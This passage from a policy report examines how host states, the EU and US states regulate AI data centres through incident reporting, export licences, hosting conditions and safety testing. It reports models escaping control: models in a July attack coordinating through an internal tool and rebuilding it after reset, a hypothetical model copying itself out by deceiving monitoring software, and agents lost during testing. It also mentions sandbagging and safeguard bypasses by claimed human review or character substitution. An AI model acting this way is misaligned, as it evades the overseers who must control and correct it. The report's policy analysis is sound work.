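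| 15 days | Nothing to California | Nothing | Nothing new; the final report follows about a month after the fuller notice |

The states' 24-hour rule applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured, so the rule does not cover it before then, even if the stolen model could assist with a biological weapon.

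In the example as it stands, the only compulsory report in the first 15 days goes to the EU. The host state learns of the theft only if someone chooses to tell it, even though the theft happened there and its police are best placed to search the building. The AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, as Arnold and Llerena note. A host state could therefore negotiate such an agreement in advance.

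An EU host state would be better informed, but another member state might be notified first. Under NIS2, a cloud or data-centre company generally reports to the member state where it has its main establishment in the EU. A US company with its European head office in Ireland would notify Ireland of a theft in Finland, and the Irish authorities would then have to inform Finland. The operator could not easily avoid reporting by arguing that the service was never interrupted, because a 2024 EU regulation also makes it reportable when a suspected attacker has compromised the confidentiality of data that a cloud or data-centre company stores or processes. The UK's 2018 regulations are weaker here because they depend on an incident's effect on the service, and copying a file may not affect it.

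State reporting duties depend on who caused the loss. If the model had copied itself out by deceiving the monitoring software, the fourth item in the state definition would probably apply, and the developer would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. The developer would not have to report the spy's theft to these states, even though the loss would be much the same. The EU Code treats both as a serious breach with a five-day deadline.

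The deadlines also depend on the operator notifying the developer. If the operator investigates for a week first, the developer has nothing to report during that week. Only a contract or a cyber law would oblige the operator to notify the developer sooner.

The reporting gap is larger for the facility's other customers. If one of the start-up's clients used its open-weight model to break into a hospital, none of the AI laws in the table would require the start-up to report it. California encourages reports about models below its threshold but does not require them. It also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an operator's technician could file a report. The technician would have the limited protection against retaliation that whistleblowers abroad have.

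A host state could close most of these gaps with one condition in the operator's licence. The operator would have to notify a named authority within 24 hours of discovering a theft or suspected theft of model weights, an intrusion into the systems that control the chips, or an AI agent acting outside its permissions, even if no one was harmed. The first notice could be a few lines long, with a fuller report after 72 hours. The operator would also have to tell the affected customer at once. Its contracts would have to require each frontier developer to send the host state a copy of any incident report the developer files elsewhere about a model running at the site.

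Such a notice would seldom stop a theft in progress, because the thief may need less than a day to copy the file. But it could warn other data centres in the country before the same thief reached them, and help the police preserve evidence. Some notices would be false alarms, since a large outgoing transfer may turn out to be a routine backup. Two-stage reporting limits the work these create, because the operator can withdraw a mistaken notice before writing the longer report.

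### Secrecy and shared learning

Governments have good reasons to keep security reports secret. A report on a theft describes how the thief got in, so publishing it before the company has fixed the weakness would help other thieves. Companies also write more frankly if competitors and journalists cannot read their reports. KPMG notes that California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Illinois exempts them too, along with unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers.

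Safety depends instead on sharing details, because other developers can prevent a failure only if they learn how it happened. At a security conference in August 2026, two OpenAI employees explained how the models in the July attack had cooperated. Küsters reports that the models used an internal tool for distributing software as a shared message board, where one could post a working method of attack for the rest to use. OpenAI reset the board and closed the openings, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Any company that runs many agents at once could check its own systems for the same weakness, but only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

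In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points to industries where reporting rules spread such lessons beyond one organisation. Küsters cites aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. AI has no equivalent investigators for events like the July attack, which was comparable to a test-flight accident.

The two needs conflict less if the authority sends different parts of a report to different readers at different times. The technical details of an open weakness can go to the security agency and the exposed companies, and stay secret until those companies have fixed it. Security researchers already work this way, often giving a software maker 90 days before they publish. A summary of what the model did, which safeguard failed and how the company noticed can go to the safety authority within days. Some facts remain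 dangerous after the repair, such as a general method of escaping from sandboxes or intelligence about which state holds a stolen model. Governments would have to share those in closed groups.

Existing laws do only part of this. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but Gluck notes that it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients includes no foreign government, so a host state cannot rely on California to send it reports. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of how they use their models internally. These assessments may contain early signs of danger.

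The public will get an anonymised yearly summary of reported incidents, starting in 2027 in California. So few companies meet the laws' thresholds that a description detailed enough to learn from would often identify the company involved.

A security channel could also replace the safety channel. California can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and developers can then follow that rule instead. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the federal rule need not require any report to California. If reports went to a federal agency that classifies them, the state's safety officials might know less than before. If a host state lets its cyber agency receive all reports, it should therefore require the agency to pass a summary to whoever is responsible for AI safety.

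The EU Code is the best current model for what a report should contain. It requires developers to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and set out the corrective measures. They must update the European AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must also look for incidents outside their own records, such as in press reports and research papers. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria to make reports comparable across countries, and a host state could base its form on them.

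### Early experience

The new reporting systems have produced little public evidence so far. California's law has been in force for less than a year, New York's has not yet taken effect, and enforcement of the EU Code began only in August. Most public information about the July attack comes from the two companies' statements and an investigation.

That investigation suggests that voluntary disclosure omits many incidents. According to the complaint that California filed in November, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These are allegations, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. Still, an order to produce records seems to have revealed about three times as many incidents as the company had made public. Xinhua reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition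 and public nuisance laws.

The lawsuit could lead a company to investigate less thoroughly or write less down if it expects its reports to become evidence against it. Arnold and Llerena identify a similar incentive in rules that require a report only after a risk assessment but set no minimum standards for the assessment, because a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. A host state could also bar the use of prompt, honest reports as evidence while keeping the company liable for what it did.

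OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's original law, urged the state in August to strengthen its rules by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). An expert cited in the article said new rules might also hold back competitors who cannot afford such monitoring. The proposal would still fix a real weakness, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. On November 18, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The legislature would have to enact those recommendations.

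### The Paris Call

Governments have also begun to discuss cross-border alerts. Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call in Paris on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories, including Canada, France, Japan, Norway, the UK, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face. It does not list the United States, China or Google.

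The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. This is broader than the American state laws in that it covers warning signs, which come before the harm. It also covers stolen weights and disobedient models in one alert system, so a government would not have to decide whether an event was a security or a safety matter before passing it on.

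The text gives much less detail on how this would work. It sets no deadline, names no office to receive alerts, and does not define a control incident. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

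For the example facility, the Paris Call would help only if the host state and the developer had both signed, and preferably the operator too. Even then, it would not require anyone to notify the host state on the night of the theft. A host state that signs could ask the other governments to agree on a contact point in each country and a 24-hour deadline for reporting stolen weights. This would take little effort, and they would not have to agree on what counts as a loss of control.

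## What existing hosting agreements and licences require

Governments and companies have already written conditions for hosted AI chips, but many of the texts are secret. The US AI Diffusion Rule and host states' data-centre laws are public. For the largest Gulf deals, the evidence that strict conditions exist is mostly statements by companies or governments. Secret conditions may work well, but they are weak evidence for any of the three views.

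### Microsoft and G42 in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an Emirati AI company, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the agreement binds the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with both governments. Neither company has published the text.

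Microsoft's November 2025 post about its Emirati investments gives the fullest description of the agreement. The agreement covers network and building security, limits on exporting technology, data handling, "responsible AI", and checks on who the customers are. The companies promise to meet or exceed US standards in each area. Only "responsible AI" clearly covers how a model behaves, and Microsoft does not explain what it requires of either company. The promise to meet US standards also means little here, because the United States has no general federal standard for how safely a model must behave.

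Under the Biden administration, Microsoft obtained licences for the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so if Microsoft counted by that measure, the total of 81,900 is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, or three-quarters of the example facility. Microsoft says it obtained the first licences largely because of its work to meet strict security conditions. It says the second set came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but does not list them.

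It also names no auditor, mentioning only a compliance system based on "auditing standards". *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2024 press report that US Defense Department contractors audit the sites for weaknesses that China could exploit. Auditors with that task would have little reason to check whether a model helps users make a pathogen.

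The same press report describes one term that limits use, which bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance. G42 also needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces. According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 absorbed much of DarkMatter, a company involved in hacking and spying on journalists and activists. Microsoft can enforce the surveillance ban by withdrawing its cloud services, but it would be acting against a company that it partly owns and helps to direct.

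#### What the visitors saw

The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 showed them documents listing more than 100 controls from NIST's general security catalogue, along with the terms of its US export licences, which included inspections, record-keeping and a duty to notify BIS of any failure to comply. The documents also described customer checks, with particular scrutiny of anyone training a frontier model. These checks come close to the check on intended use that the US export rules mostly lack.

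The researchers found the claims plausible and consistent with normal industry practice, but could not fully verify them. They also doubted that commercial security would stop a determined state. The UAE government paid for some of the visitors' travel and accommodation, but did not fund the research or influence the text. Visitors on a tour can confirm that a building has guards and locked doors, but they learn very little about what customers run on the chips.

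Some of the secrecy serves the host state. G42's subsidiary Core42 adds encryption software to Microsoft's cloud, so a foreign government that used its own law to demand customers' data could obtain it but not read it. G42's executives cited a national genome project with about 700,000 DNA samples, which Emirati law generally requires companies to keep in the country. The encryption protects patients well, but it also means that US officials could not read what a customer was doing at a site that depends on meeting US conditions. On the conflict view, such blind spots usually result from the home state's security rules, but here the host state wanted the secrecy.

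A G42 executive complained to the researchers that compliance had made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to less strictly controlled competitors. The executive wanted the United States to apply one standard worldwide. A host state that adds safety conditions can expect similar complaints, and will have a better answer to them if neighbouring countries impose the same conditions.

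### The Gulf approvals of November 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The "rigorous security and reporting requirements" attached to these approvals remain unpublished. The department said its Bureau of Industry and Security "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still open when it announced the approvals.

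The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, so each approval covers about 7% of a gigawatt. The institute calls the requirements a "vague mandate" and expects the approvals to serve as a model for far larger exports, so what the requirements contain matters for more than the chips already approved.

"Reporting" could mean chip counts, customer lists, thefts or harm caused by a model. The best available clue is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had written ten months earlier and which required reports on chips, customers and breaches of the conditions. If BIS reused that approach, the Gulf companies are not required to report how models behave, but this is a guess.

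#### From licences to approved companies

The legal basis for the UAE changed within eight months. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced a much more favourable status for the country. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the UAE government, approved companies, and US companies operating in the country, including Amazon and xAI, could now obtain advanced chips without a licence.

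Approval is given company by company. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the only approved Emirati businesses are G42 and Core42, and their approval lapses on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts first. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that G42 has nine months to become American, which would end at about the same time. He also reports critics' fears that Beijing could rent the capacity. The November 2026 rule on remote access now limits such rentals in the UAE as elsewhere.

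It is unclear what happened to the conditions of November 2025. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check whether licensed shipments can move to an exemption. Conditions written into a licence may not apply to a shipment that no longer needs one. BIS may have attached similar conditions to G42's approval, since Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the agency cited Emirati commitments to protect sensitive US technology. But the public cannot tell whether those commitments are stricter or looser than the earlier terms.

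Exporters must still check for blacklisted parties, forbidden uses and sanctions, and keep records, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Core42 says the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). That may prove true, but Core42 is one of the two companies that gain most from the change. The change does not cover Humain. Saudi Arabia is still in a group of countries for which advanced chips need a licence, so the unpublished conditions probably still apply there.

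BIS justified the upgrade mainly by the UAE's status as a major US defence partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, to which Iran responded with its drone strikes of March 2026. Both reasons concern alliance rather than safe conduct, as the conflict view predicts. The upgrade also weakens one premise of the sufficiency view, that security rules come with dependable licences and penalties. The licence requirement for G42 ended soon after the conditions took shape, and a safety duty attached to that licence might have ended with it.

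### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the most detailed public set of hosting conditions written by any government. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, but offered easier routes to countries and companies that the US government trusted. Operators could become validated end users, approved in advance to receive chips, if they met 19 conditions, which touched on all five shared requirements.

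| Requirement | What the operator had to do | What the condition left out |
|---|---|---|
| Model-weight protection | Keep the most advanced weights on dedicated devices, limit outgoing data and pass a yearly outside assessment | Weights that a developer chose to publish |
| Insider controls | Vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude former employees of certain governments and armed forces, and run an insider-threat programme | AI agents with access to the site |
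| Customer identity checks | Investigate end users; operators approved for a single country also had to send BIS customer lists twice a year | The risks of a trusted customer's model |
| Misuse monitoring | Keep records of use and prevent use for weapons programmes, repression or other forbidden purposes | Fraud and most ordinary crime |
| Incident reporting | Tell BIS about chips stolen, lost or tampered with in transit, and about any breach of the conditions | Harm caused by a model |

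The protection for weights was strong by commercial standards. An operator had to work out how much data each connection to the weights needed to send, and then cap the flow at that rate. If a thief could still have extracted the weights within six months, the connection had to run through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a 1-terabyte model, the dividing line works out at

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 0.5 megabits a second.

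The example facility's frontier developer would need about 48 megabits a second to serve 100,000 people at once, so it would have had to use such an interface. The rule also required procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. The host government is one of the parties most able to do that, so the US government was asking operators to prepare for a conflict with the country whose permits they depended on.

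The condition on forbidden uses covered more safety concerns than preventing espionage required. Operators had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic data collection. These uses harm people in the host state or its neighbours, and the condition applied even when the customer was a trusted ally. This is the best evidence for the sufficiency view in any of the arrangements, because a security agency wrote limits on use into the terms for buying chips. But operators had to enforce those limits without being able to read what their customers computed.

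#### Where a model could be trained

The rule also required a validated operator to get permission before training the most powerful closed models, those using 10^26 operations or more, outside the United States and 18 favoured partners, including the UK, Australia and Norway. The operator could run finished models elsewhere, and could train them further there if this took no more than a quarter of the computing used in the original training.

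For a model that had used exactly 10^26 operations, the limit on further training was 2.5 × 10^25, two and a half times the level at which the EU's safety duties begin. An operator in Malaysia could therefore have altered a frontier model substantially, and one in Norway could have trained the whole model from scratch, without anyone testing the result. The rule governed where training took place, and regulation of the resulting model was left to other laws.

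BIS exempted weights that a developer intentionally published from all of the conditions. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, so fewer closed models would have needed protection as open-weight models improved. This makes sense for security, since there is little point in guarding what a rival can download. But it works against safety, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous when anyone can download it.

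#### Norway and Malaysia

Import requirements depended heavily on the host state's place on the list. A Norwegian company in Norway could import chips after certifying that it would not pass them on improperly or help outsiders train the most advanced models, while a Malaysian company needed a licence for any large order. Malaysia, like most countries outside the favoured group, had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The example facility would have used 70% of that allocation.

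The company could have obtained more by becoming a validated end user for Malaysia, with a limit of 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 and 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) by 2027, but only if the two governments had reached an arrangement. Large US cloud companies had a simpler route, in which one approval covered many countries, provided they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any single country outside the favoured group.

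Under these quotas, a careless developer in Norway faced fewer controls than a careful one in Malaysia. However, BIS applied its site-security list to all validated operators, including American ones building in less favoured countries. A company could also overcome a poor national ranking through its own precautions, which an embargo would not allow.

#### A rule that existed on paper

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO later found the planned repeal was not yet a final decision, because the department had not begun the necessary procedure. GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Congress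 was entitled to review.

The conditions therefore stayed in the official code for 18 months, although no one had to obey them. In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and the provision that extends US controls to certain foreign-made chips worldwide.

No one can know how well the conditions would have worked. A host state can still use the text as a draft, because the terms on weights and staff do not depend on American law. Writing "as required by BIS" into a permit would be unwise, though, because a new administration in Washington could then remove the permit's requirements without consulting the host.

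### The risks that the home state worries about

In its August 2026 paper on frontier data centres overseas, Brookings argues that the United States should ask which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what terms. It considers four dangers: theft or sabotage, the host government's legal powers, dependence on facilities that are costly to move, and physical attack.

The paper is the first in a planned series, and Google's charitable arm funds the project. The paper mainly defines the problem, but the four dangers it identifies are a useful guide to what a home state will try to negotiate.

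The arrangements above deal with theft in the most detail. The Diffusion Rule's quotas would also have limited dependence on any one country, and its planning for chip seizures addressed the host government's power to take hardware. Encryption like Core42's reduces the government's power to read data. Physical attack is the hardest to cover. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee a building's safety, and that defences against drones are expensive and unreliable.

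The danger depends on what the chips are used for. Brookings is most concerned about sites that develop frontier models, whether by training them or by running them for research. Being close to users matters more for serving finished models than for developing new ones. A host state that wants local AI services but cannot supervise frontier training could therefore allow the example facility's largest customer to serve its model, and require separate permission before the customer switched the chips to training a new one. An operator can detect such a switch fairly well without reading any content.

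All four dangers threaten the United States or its companies. A well-guarded model in American hands could also harm a host state's residents. A home state has less reason to bargain over that risk, so the host will usually have to raise it.

### An American lease with a safety term

One US order combined security and safety conditions for domestic data centres. On January 14, 2025, the day after the Diffusion Rule took effect, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which directed the defence and energy departments to lease federal land to companies that would build frontier AI data centres. The companies had to follow standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security, including explicit protection for model weights. Developers that owned or ran the sites also had to cooperate with the US AI Safety Institute in evaluating the models there for national-security and other significant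 risks.

This is close to what the supplement view recommends, and it needed no new law on AI. The government controlled something that developers wanted, and asked for access to their models in return. A host state that controls land, permits or a grid connection could ask for similar access, but it would need its own evaluators or an agreement to rely on someone else's.

The order had an important weakness as a safety measure: it required cooperation in testing but set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop using a model. President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, before anyone had built a data centre under it. His replacement order also makes federal land available for data centres, but it concentrates on faster permits and drops the testing requirement. The episode shows that a government can write both kinds of condition into one lease, but not how a developer would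 behave once testing began.

### What host states demand

Host states rely mostly on general laws about critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and investment. They wrote many of these laws with banks, hospitals and government records in mind, and the laws cover an AI data centre because it is a large computing facility.

**Australia** has one of the strictest regimes. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of important data centres to register their owners, report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, and run a programme to manage risks from hackers, suppliers, staff and physical hazards. Operators must identify their critical workers and assess whether they are suitable. In a grave cyber emergency, the government can direct an operator to act and, as a last resort, have its signals intelligence agency intervene directly in the operator's systems. To an American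 developer, that last power is an example of the jurisdictional risk Brookings describes.

But whether the Act covers a data centre depends mainly on whose data it holds. To be covered, the business has to serve a government body or hold important data for another critical service, such as a hospital or an electricity company. If the example facility were in Australia and served only a foreign developer, a small start-up and a research group, much of the Act might not apply. One hospital contract could change that without changing how dangerous the frontier model is.

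**The United Kingdom** declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This made them a priority for government support in emergencies but did not by itself give them new duties. The 2018 cyber regulations require cloud companies to take proportionate security measures, and the pending bill would extend the regulations to most data centres. Investors must notify the government before taking large stakes in certain AI and data-infrastructure businesses, and ministers can block a purchase or attach conditions to it.

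None of these rules covers what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute is able to assess this, but it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, wherever the models run. The UK has kept this testing separate from its hosting conditions, although it could add a testing term to them more easily than any other country could.

**Malaysia** addresses some of the home state's concerns. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, tranship them there or send them through the country. The November 2026 advice against serving seven blacklisted companies has a similar purpose. A 2024 cybersecurity law requires risk assessments, audits and incident reports from organisations that the authorities designate as critical. These conditions cover where chips go, who uses them and whether systems are secure, but they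 would not prevent an approved customer from releasing a dangerous model.

**Norway** comes closer to asking what data centres are used for. Since January 2025, data-centre operators there have had to register with the communications regulator and meet security requirements. Ministers wanted to know who owned the sites and what services they provided, partly to discourage cryptocurrency mining. In June 2025 the government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centres that mine cryptocurrency by the most power-intensive methods. The ban was meant to save electricity, but a state that can refuse a site because of what its computers will calculate could also refuse one whose customers will not describe the models they intend to train.

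Some host states may be giving up powers they will later want. CSIS describes a plan by Microsoft and G42 for a cloud region in Kenya where other countries' data could be stored but remain under those countries' laws. This would attract foreign governments that worry about their records. But if the arrangement extended to AI services, Kenya might be unable to investigate a harmful model running within its borders. A host state could limit such immunity from its laws to stored data and keep its authority over what runs on the chips.

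### The arrangements compared

In the table, "required" means the terms impose a clear duty, and "partial" means they cover only some of the risk or some of the sites. "Undisclosed" means a duty may exist but nobody has published it.

| Arrangement | Model-weight protection | Insider controls | Customer identity checks | Misuse monitoring | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, with the related US licences | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Required, by Microsoft's account | Partial: a reported ban on surveillance | Partial: breaches of licence terms |
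| US approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| G42's licence-free status, July 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partial: exporters' checks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, for validated operators (never enforced, now rescinded) | Required | Required | Required | Partial: records and forbidden uses | Partial: chips and breaches of conditions |
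| Australia, for data centres under its infrastructure law | Partial: general cybersecurity | Required | Absent | Absent | Required for cyber incidents |
| United Kingdom, under the 2018 regulations | Partial: cloud companies only | Partial: cloud companies only | Absent | Absent | Partial: cloud companies only |
| Malaysia | Partial: designated organisations | Partial: designated organisations | Partial: advice on blacklisted companies | Absent | Partial: designated organisations |

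## Requirements that only safety rules contain, and conflicts with security

The public hosting terms now in force cover buildings, staff, customers and chips, but none sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. Safety rules add four requirements: testing a model for dangerous capabilities, withholding it if the risk is too high, letting outsiders check the result, and stopping a model already in use. The EU provisions in the table come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and most of the California ones come from Kodama and Chen.

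| Requirement | EU Code | US state law | Whom a host state could bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The developer tests for each serious risk before release | California: large developers publish and follow their own plan for assessing catastrophic risk | The developer; the operator could only ask for proof |
| A risk threshold that bars release | The developer sets risk tiers and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable | California: no state threshold, but the developer's own commitments bind it | The developer; the operator could refuse to run a model without a certificate |
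| Independent evaluation | Qualified outsiders test the model, with two exceptions | Illinois: yearly independent audits. California: developers describe their use of third parties | The developer; the operator could provide a room and chips |
| Authority to halt a model | The developer restricts, withdraws or recalls a model if necessary | California: none yet | Both |

### What each requirement involves

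The Code requires testers to try at least as hard as a real wrongdoer would to bring out a model's abilities. They must also limit the chance that the model hides what it can do (sandbagging). One method the Code lists is a human uplift study, which typically has two groups of novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, one with the model's help and one without. The difference in their results shows how much the model adds.

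An operator cannot run such tests on a closed model, because it has neither the weights nor a version without safeguards. The host state could require the operator to obtain proof of testing before providing chips for a new model. The start-up's open-weight model is much easier to test. The host state could download the original, run it on about 13 chips, and order the start-up to hand over its adapted version for comparison.

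Some dangerous use of a model happens inside the developer's company before release. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A host state would want the same summary if the developer used the facility for its own research.

The Code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. For each main danger, the developer defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and later improvements may make the model more capable. Before release, the developer must justify its decision in a report to the European AI Office. These requirements are stricter than a promise to test, but they are open to Khlaaf and Myers West's objection that AI companies choose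 their own limits.

California fines a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published plan. The maximum fine is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a vague plan is hard to violate. A host state could set its own stricter threshold, but it would need experts to defend the number. Using the developer's tiers would be easier. The Code already requires each developer to describe the safeguards a model will need at each tier, so a licence could bar the operator from running a model until the developer certifies that those safeguards are in place.

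The Code's outside evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the developer. The developer may do without them if its model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search. Few people have these skills, so the second exception could matter a lot. A host state could narrow it by keeping a list of evaluators it accepts. After release, the developer must also give outsiders free access for further research, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

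A host state can directly order the operator to shut down a customer's chips. The operator controls the power and the network connection, so it can comply without knowing what the chips are running, but it cannot shut down just one model. At the example facility, an order against the frontier developer's newest model would also cut off people using its older ones, unless the developer had separated the models. Copies in other countries would keep running, and only the developer could withdraw them.

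The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses. In California, a similar power is so far only a recommendation. A bill introduced in the US House in July would let the federal government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

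Security concerns can lead a company to withdraw a model even without such a law, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026. The withdrawal is good evidence for the sufficiency view, though it concerned the kind of harm that security officials look for.

### Security tests that produce safety evidence

The US government already tests models for security reasons, and some of the results are useful for safety. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.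 Experts from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated similar earlier agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In earlier work with Anthropic, the testers found they could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses, and a safety regulator would have wanted the same test and repair.

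But the tests check for dangers to national security, so they may miss a model that gives bad medical advice or wipes a customer's files by mistake. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST mentions no result that would oblige a developer to withhold a model. CAISI is also fragile. SecureWorld points out that it has no permanent legal standing and that one director lost the job after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic.

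A second scheme followed on June 2, when the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Since the measure concerns cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

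The order says that nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system.

In September the White House added an accord with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) presents it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the accord, but the commitments are mostly about safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards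 for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Once a developer is paying for an audit, however, a host state can ask for a copy at little extra cost.

#### The bills before Congress

Three bills would create a regulator for frontier AI within the Commerce Department, which already issues chip licences. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The same department could then control both where the chips go and which models may run on them.

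- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require human oversight. The power to issue emergency halts would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before release, based on checks by independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the administration's current approach permanent. Its sponsor, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had argued for legislation in September by citing both national security and the loss of control over AI agents.
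- **The FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations but set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, introduced in July, included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

None of these is law. If one passed, a US order to halt an American developer's model would probably stop it at the example facility too. The host state would benefit from that protection but have no say in when the US government issued such an order.

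### Outside evaluators and locked enclaves

A secure enclave protects weights by keeping people and unfamiliar code away from them, but a thorough evaluation brings in both. The Code says evaluators should get whatever access the tests need, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can fairly object that every evaluator is another potential insider, and that this version is the one a thief would most want.

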